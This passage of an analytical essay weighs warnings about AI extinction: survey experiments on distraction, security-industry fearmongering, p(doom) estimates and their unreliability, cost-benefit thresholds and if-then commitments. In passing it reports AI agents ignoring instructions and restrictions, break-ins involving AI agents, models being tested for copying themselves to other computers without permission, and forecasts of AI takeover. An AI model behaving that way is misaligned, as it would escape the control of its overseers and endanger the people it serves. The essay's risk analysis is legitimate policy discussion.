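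The limited attention that legislators give to AI can grow, though. Suppose they spend 100 hours a year on it, all on present harms. If warnings about extinction raise the total to 200 hours and present harms get 60% of it, they receive 120 hours, up from 100. If the total rises only to 130, the same 60% is 78 hours, and the critics are right. The dispute is partly about how much new attention the warnings attract, which researchers could measure.

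The record from 2023 offers some evidence that concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms, and some evidence that it doesn't. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the larger dangers. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. One grant proves little, and the foundation may have chosen it before the statement appeared, but it shows that work on present harms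 was still being funded.

### The survey experiments

The best evidence so far is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

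Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be. As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

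| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

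The asterisks mark results that could be due to chance once we allow for the number of tests. This correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 only just failed the corrected test, so it is the one real hint of distraction. Study 3 was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, and the drop did not reappear.

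Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. One would expect a catastrophe for humanity to score much higher than misinformation, so ratings out of ten may be too coarse to show which harms people would prioritize.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline immediately makes readers care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but a few headlines can't establish that. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading, whereas critics fear the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also worry about every risk at once, while a minister who can bring forward only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism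 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Warnings about extinction may also do little to capture the public's attention. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. That makes the warnings less likely to distract from work on present harms, and it supports Carlini's practice of starting with the nearer risks.

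### When the belief itself does damage

Even if warnings about AI distract nobody, they could hurt people now by making it seem more capable than it is. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), blames exaggerated claims about what AI can do for its use in war and health care, where he thinks it isn't ready. A hospital manager who keeps hearing that AI is becoming superhuman may trust it with decisions that it gets wrong. The warnings of 2026 should in principle make managers more cautious, since they describe agents that ignore instructions, but a manager could easily remember only the claim that AI is becoming superhuman.

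Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He gives the July break-in as an example, because he believes OpenAI ran reckless tests to reach what it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. He grants that the company's hopes of selling shares may have played a part, but after talking to people connected with the AI companies, he thinks belief explains more of their behaviour than marketing does.

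Seymour traces the same reasoning back to 2015, when fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI. The argument was that if someone is going to build the technology, it should be someone conscientious. This may be the most damaging criticism of the companies that issue warnings, because it applies even if they are sincere. The more dangerous they believe the technology is, the better their excuse for hurrying. But the criticism is about how they responded to the danger, so a person who shares Carlini's worries can agree with it.

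### The security industry and fear

Security professionals use the term FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, for the tactic of frightening people into buying something. The computer designer Gene Amdahl popularized the term in the 1970s, when he complained that IBM's sales staff used the tactic on customers who were considering his machines. It suits the security business particularly well, because customers can't see most of the attacks a product prevents and have to take the seller's word for the danger.

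The best-known case is a computer virus called Michelangelo, which was due to erase infected machines on 6 March 1992. John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, told reporters that it might affect as many as five million computers. The virus did destroy some people's files, but later estimates put the number of affected computers at 10,000 to 20,000, so McAfee's figure was at least 250 times too high. Sales of antivirus software had soared in the meantime, and his company sold shares to the public that October.

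Experts who remember such episodes are quick to suspect another. Brenner complains that Amodei's botnet forecast, which Ciaran Martin found technically unsupported, encourages the fear, uncertainty and doubt (FUD) that the industry has spent years trying to escape. FUD persists in milder forms. Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026) soberly treats Hubinger's figure of more than 10% as a personal assessment and recommends independent testing, but it ends with an advertisement for the company's service for removing people's details from data brokers' lists.

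False alarms do lasting damage because listeners use them to judge the next warning. Suppose that 80% of warnings from reliable experts come true, compared with 10% from unreliable ones, and that you think a group of experts is equally likely to be either. You should give its first warning a 45% chance of coming true. If it doesn't come true, the chance that the group is reliable falls to 18%, and you should give its second warning only a 23% chance. The experts may have learned a great deal between the two warnings, as people did between OpenAI's false alarm over GPT-2 and the models of 2026, but a listener who knows only their record can't tell.

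It isn't always clear what counts as a false alarm. Before 2000, engineers warned that many programs stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm. The repairs did prevent some problems. But some countries that had done much less also had few problems, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary.

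A warning that includes a probability is fairer to both sides. A danger given a 10% chance will probably not happen, so a decade without it would not show that Hubinger was wrong, although many such estimates from the same people could eventually show a pattern of error. Amodei gave no probability for his botnet warning, so he could not defend it this way if September 2027 passes without one.

Security researchers also have a better way to convince people of a flaw, which is to demonstrate it. They write an exploit, show it to the maintainers, and publish it once there is a fix. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did much the same when they had a model search the Enron emails for secrets before predicting that blackmailers would use models this way. Researchers can't demonstrate an extinction, but they can test some of the steps it would require, such as whether a model can copy itself to another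 computer without permission, and report failures as readily as successes. A company about to sell shares has less reason to publish the failures, so outsiders should run some of these tests too.

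## How to act when nobody knows the probability

Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer would provide evidence about one step towards a catastrophe, but it wouldn't establish the probability of the catastrophe. Companies and governments have to act without knowing that probability. To justify preparing now, they need some reason to think that the danger is large enough to be worth the money and effort, and that waiting for better evidence would leave too little time, but they don't need a precise figure.

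### From 0.38% to 99.99%

People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the chance that AI causes a disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who calls his figure "ridiculously high". The two lowest numbers in the table come from a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with good records of predicting events such as elections) spent months trying to persuade one another.

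| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | No date |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom" | No date |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | No date |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction | 2100 |
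| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction | 2100 |
| Yann LeCun | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | No date |

Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so they are not all estimating the same thing. Someone could consistently give 20% for the broad meaning and 2% for the narrow one. Hinton says that anybody who offers such a number, presumably including himself, is "really just making a wild guess".

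Other warnings include a timeframe but no probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also lists many sceptics.

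News reports can blur the figures further. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) describes a study whose respondents gave a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. The headline reported this as one in five scientists thinking that AI could develop dangerous capabilities. A group in which everyone gives a 20% chance is very different from one in which a fifth are worried and the rest are not.

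Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This preference doesn't tell us how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone might want a slowdown mainly to protect jobs. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who would accept a month's delay for safety tests with people who want a permanent ban.

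The response rate matters as much as the wording. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,000 want a slowdown. If 40% of those 2,000 reply but only 10% of the others do, each group gives 800 answers, and half of the respondents favour a slowdown even though only a fifth of the researchers do. So we can't tell what researchers think from a headline percentage unless we also know who answered.

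*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. They were asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with the 2024 survey in which more than half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

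### Why the estimates may be worthless

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. They consider the methods a forecaster might use to convince a sceptic, and find that none works for extinction.

Most forecasters start from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, points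 out that this would probably produce a very low figure, but for today's technology rather than the technology people fear.

A forecaster can sometimes use a theory instead. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can count small impacts, work out how much rarer large ones are, and calculate how much dust a large one would throw up. No comparable theory exists for how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

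Even a good theory can leave something out. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that physicists correctly concluded in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But the designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

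The remaining option is to trust forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why this doesn't work for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate the chance of a one-in-a-million event 10,000-fold. But the two agree whenever the true chance is at least 1%, so their overall scores are almost identical. With one standard scoring method, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

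Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

This is a convincing argument against relying on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. It is weaker for smaller catastrophes, some of which have a partial reference class. For example, the record of computer worms since 1998 gives a crude estimate of how often a worm causes $10 billion of damage.

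If the argument shows that nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, it also shows that nobody can justify one in a million. One of the essay's readers noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Their defence is that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify their estimate first. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

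Another reader pointed out that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, which would be a difficulty even for perfect forecasters. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected engineers to divert it, the chance of extinction might be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be foolish. A low estimate for AI may similarly assume that companies will work hard on safety, in which case it is not a reason to work less hard.

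Molly Hickman, who was a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends using numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* because stated probabilities let other people hold forecasters to account. Words can hide large disagreements. In a poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, but one person's "somewhat likely" could mean 15% and another's 60%. Numbers don't remove all the confusion, though. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

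### Two measures and three probabilities

A government that declines to estimate the probability still has to decide how much to spend. If it spends nothing because the probability is unknown, it does what it would do if it were sure the probability was negligible.

In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, Aryeh Englander, who was studying AI risk for a doctorate, suggests a way around part of the problem. He thinks p(doom) matters only for specific decisions, so the first step is to work out the probability at which a decision would change. We then need to know only whether the true probability is above or below that threshold.

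Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, r the share of such catastrophes that some measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. On average, the measure is worth its cost if

p × H × r > C

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. Preparation, such as outside testing of models and stocks of protective equipment, would cost $2 billion and prevent a tenth of such catastrophes. Restriction, such as a long ban on training better models, would cost $200 billion in lost benefits and prevent half of them. The table covers each measure separately.

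| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected loss (p × H) | Preparation: average benefit minus cost | Restriction: average benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | −$1 billion | −$195 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | +$8 billion | −$150 billion |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | +$98 billion | +$300 billion |

If the probability is 1%, preparation is well worth doing and restriction is a large waste. At 10%, restriction is the better of the two, and at 0.1%, neither is worthwhile. The thresholds are 0.2% for preparation and 4% for restriction. Two people who put the probability at 0.38% and 3% would therefore both prepare without restricting, despite their eightfold disagreement.

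The example also shows why people who disagree about p(doom) argue so fiercely about bans and pauses. The published estimates fall on both sides of any plausible threshold for justifying a restriction with major drawbacks, but most are well above the threshold for a precaution with minor ones.

The share of catastrophes that a measure would prevent is as hard to estimate as the probability of catastrophe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, perhaps because less careful developers would take over, that share is negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe would make restrictions look worse. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to show both that the danger is real and that the ban would work.

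An average may also understate how much it is sensible to pay for protection. Most households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because losing an uninsured home could ruin them. Nielsen points out that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014, including the cost of better materials and of following building codes. A rich society will evidently pay a lot for permanent precautions. But fires happen every day, so engineers can find out which precautions work, while people preparing for an unprecedented catastrophe may never learn whether their precautions do.

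### Tiny chances of vast harm

The same arithmetic gives absurd results if the harm is large enough. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. Suppose that is 10,000 trillion people. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then amounts to 10 million deaths on average, which would seem to justify almost any sacrifice. Anyone could win any argument this way by describing a bigger disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs anything they would give up by believing.

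One reply is to count only people who are alive now, which limits the harm to about eight billion deaths. A 1% chance of extinction would still mean 80 million expected deaths, so the case for drastic measures remains. But 1% is not so small that acting on it amounts to Pascal's wager. Almost anyone would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing.

A better reply to arguments based on genuinely tiny chances is that such chances exist on both sides. If banning advanced AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, it may have a similar chance of dooming humanity, for example by preventing the invention of a model that could have stopped a pandemic. Nobody can tell which chance is larger, so they don't help us decide whether to ban it.

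The objection therefore refutes an argument that relies only on the size of the harm. Whether it applies to AI depends on how much evidence there is for the steps that would lead to extinction. There is good evidence that models can break into computers and that some ignore restrictions, but very little that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them. This seems to be more evidence than Pascal had, but not enough to estimate a probability.

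### How long preparation takes

The fourth premise of the argument was that preparing for the harms may take longer than the warning allows. Waiting for a clear sign of danger is safe only if

warning time > time to notice + time to agree + time to build

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people take three months to notice a warning sign, six to argue about it, and eighteen to build a defence. They need 27 months of warning, or nine if they have already built the defence.

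Laws can take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024, with many of its rules due to apply later. ChatGPT appeared in between, so legislators had to revise the proposal to cover a kind of product they had hardly considered.

Governments and companies can also act quickly, particularly when they only have to stop something. The US government restricted exports of Fable the same month that a jailbreak alarmed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It is much stronger for defences that take years to build, such as new encryption, and for models already released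 for download.

A fast takeoff would leave the least time to prepare. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that some leading AI researchers and executives think the world isn't ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion". Nobody knows whether one will happen, but a defence that takes years to build would be useless against it unless somebody had started building it early.

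This is the reasoning behind *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, so that society would have "the option to buy time". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Developing the tools would probably cost far less than a pause, and nobody would have to use them. But a government could use them badly or too soon, and one supporter warned in a comment published with the statement that a bad implementation could make things worse.

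### If-then commitments

Carlini proposes if-then commitments, which let people agree on what they would do if a specified event occurred without agreeing on how likely it is. For instance, he is certain that the Earth is round, but he would happily promise that if somebody conclusively proved it flat, he would support suing every government employee who had helped to hide this. He can make that promise easily because he doesn't expect to have to keep it. A sceptic who is convinced that models won't become dangerous could just as easily promise to support controls if they did.

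A sceptic can promise to act only if a particular event occurs, but if the action requires tools that take years to develop, somebody has to fund them before then. If the promise defines the event badly, the sceptic may also have to act on a false alarm.

Under its safety policy, Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Claude Mythos 5.1 as though the model could significantly help someone with modest scientific training make a known biological weapon, although the company isn't sure that it could. This is sensible because the safeguards impose a fairly small burden, and wrongly leaving them out could be disastrous. It would be much harder to accept doubt as a sufficient reason to act if the promised action were to stop developing models.

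Anthropic has also suggested a more ambitious commitment. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. This proposal has all the usual weaknesses of an if-then commitment.

Its trigger is vague because models already write much of the code for the next models, while people still make many of the decisions. An alarmed researcher could say the event has happened, while a sceptic could say the models are only tools. A better trigger would be a result that outsiders could check. For example, companies could agree to act if a model working alone for a week made as much progress on a chosen research problem as a team of experts had made in a month.

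A company that has promised to act on a trigger may also notice it too late for the promise to be of much use. OpenAI took eleven days to notice its agents' activity in July, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in.

Finally, companies can rewrite their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers without making the world any safer. But it means the least careful company can weaken everyone else's promises.

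AI companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. Countries have the same problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's objection that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A country could answer part of this objection by promising to slow down only if others do, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

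Critics already doubt that Anthropic will show the restraint it recommends. In November the Future of Life Institute published a statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The company had proposed a coordinated slowdown in June, so continuing to compete doesn't strictly break its promise. But the promise is weak because each company can keep waiting for the others to slow down.

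Carlini's own if-then statements don't have most of these problems. He writes them to keep his "future self honest", and he risks little more than embarrassment if he changes his mind. A company, however, may have billions of dollars at stake. For its promises to be credible, somebody outside the company would have to decide whether the trigger had occurred, and the company would have to face a penalty for breaking them.

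### What a false alarm would cost

Precautions have downsides even if the danger turns out to be absent or much smaller than people feared. The largest loss from a long pause might be the good that better models would have done. Carlini quotes Amodei's hopes for AI, including eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. These are forecasts by someone who sells the technology, and they deserve as much scepticism as forecasts of doom.

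Suppose, more modestly, that better models would save a million lives a year. If they were delayed by a year, a million more people would die. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 to save as many. Although that reduction sounds small, nobody knows how to show that a delay would achieve it, or even reduce the danger at all.

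How much a pause in AI development would slow medical research depends on which models it covers. Slowing chatbot development wouldn't necessarily slow medicine by the same amount. Carlini cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how employees working on drug discovery at the Chinese company Baidu had to suspend their research and give up their chips so that the company could develop a rival to ChatGPT. A restriction on the most general models might leave more computing power for narrower medical ones, but it could also deprive medical researchers of their best tool.

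Restrictions would also hurt some people more than others. If a government banned the release of downloadable models, companies and researchers who rely on them would lose a great deal, while developers who sell access to their own models might gain customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs an especially good explanation when it asks some people to sacrifice something because of a speculative risk to everyone.

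A law could require every computer chip to report to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. Carlini calls this "extremely heavy-handed" for someone who doesn't expect everybody to die, but entirely reasonable for someone who does. People would lose their privacy, and governments would gain a powerful new means of surveillance, which is one of the nearer-term harms he wants to prevent.

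A narrower scheme could cover only large data centres, because training a leading model takes far more chips than anyone has at home. This would intrude much less on ordinary people, but it would miss models already downloaded, and it might have to expand if researchers learned to train capable models with fewer chips. Precautions also differ in how easily people can undo them. After a false alarm, a company could resume training within days, but a government might be reluctant to give up a system that monitors everyone's computers.
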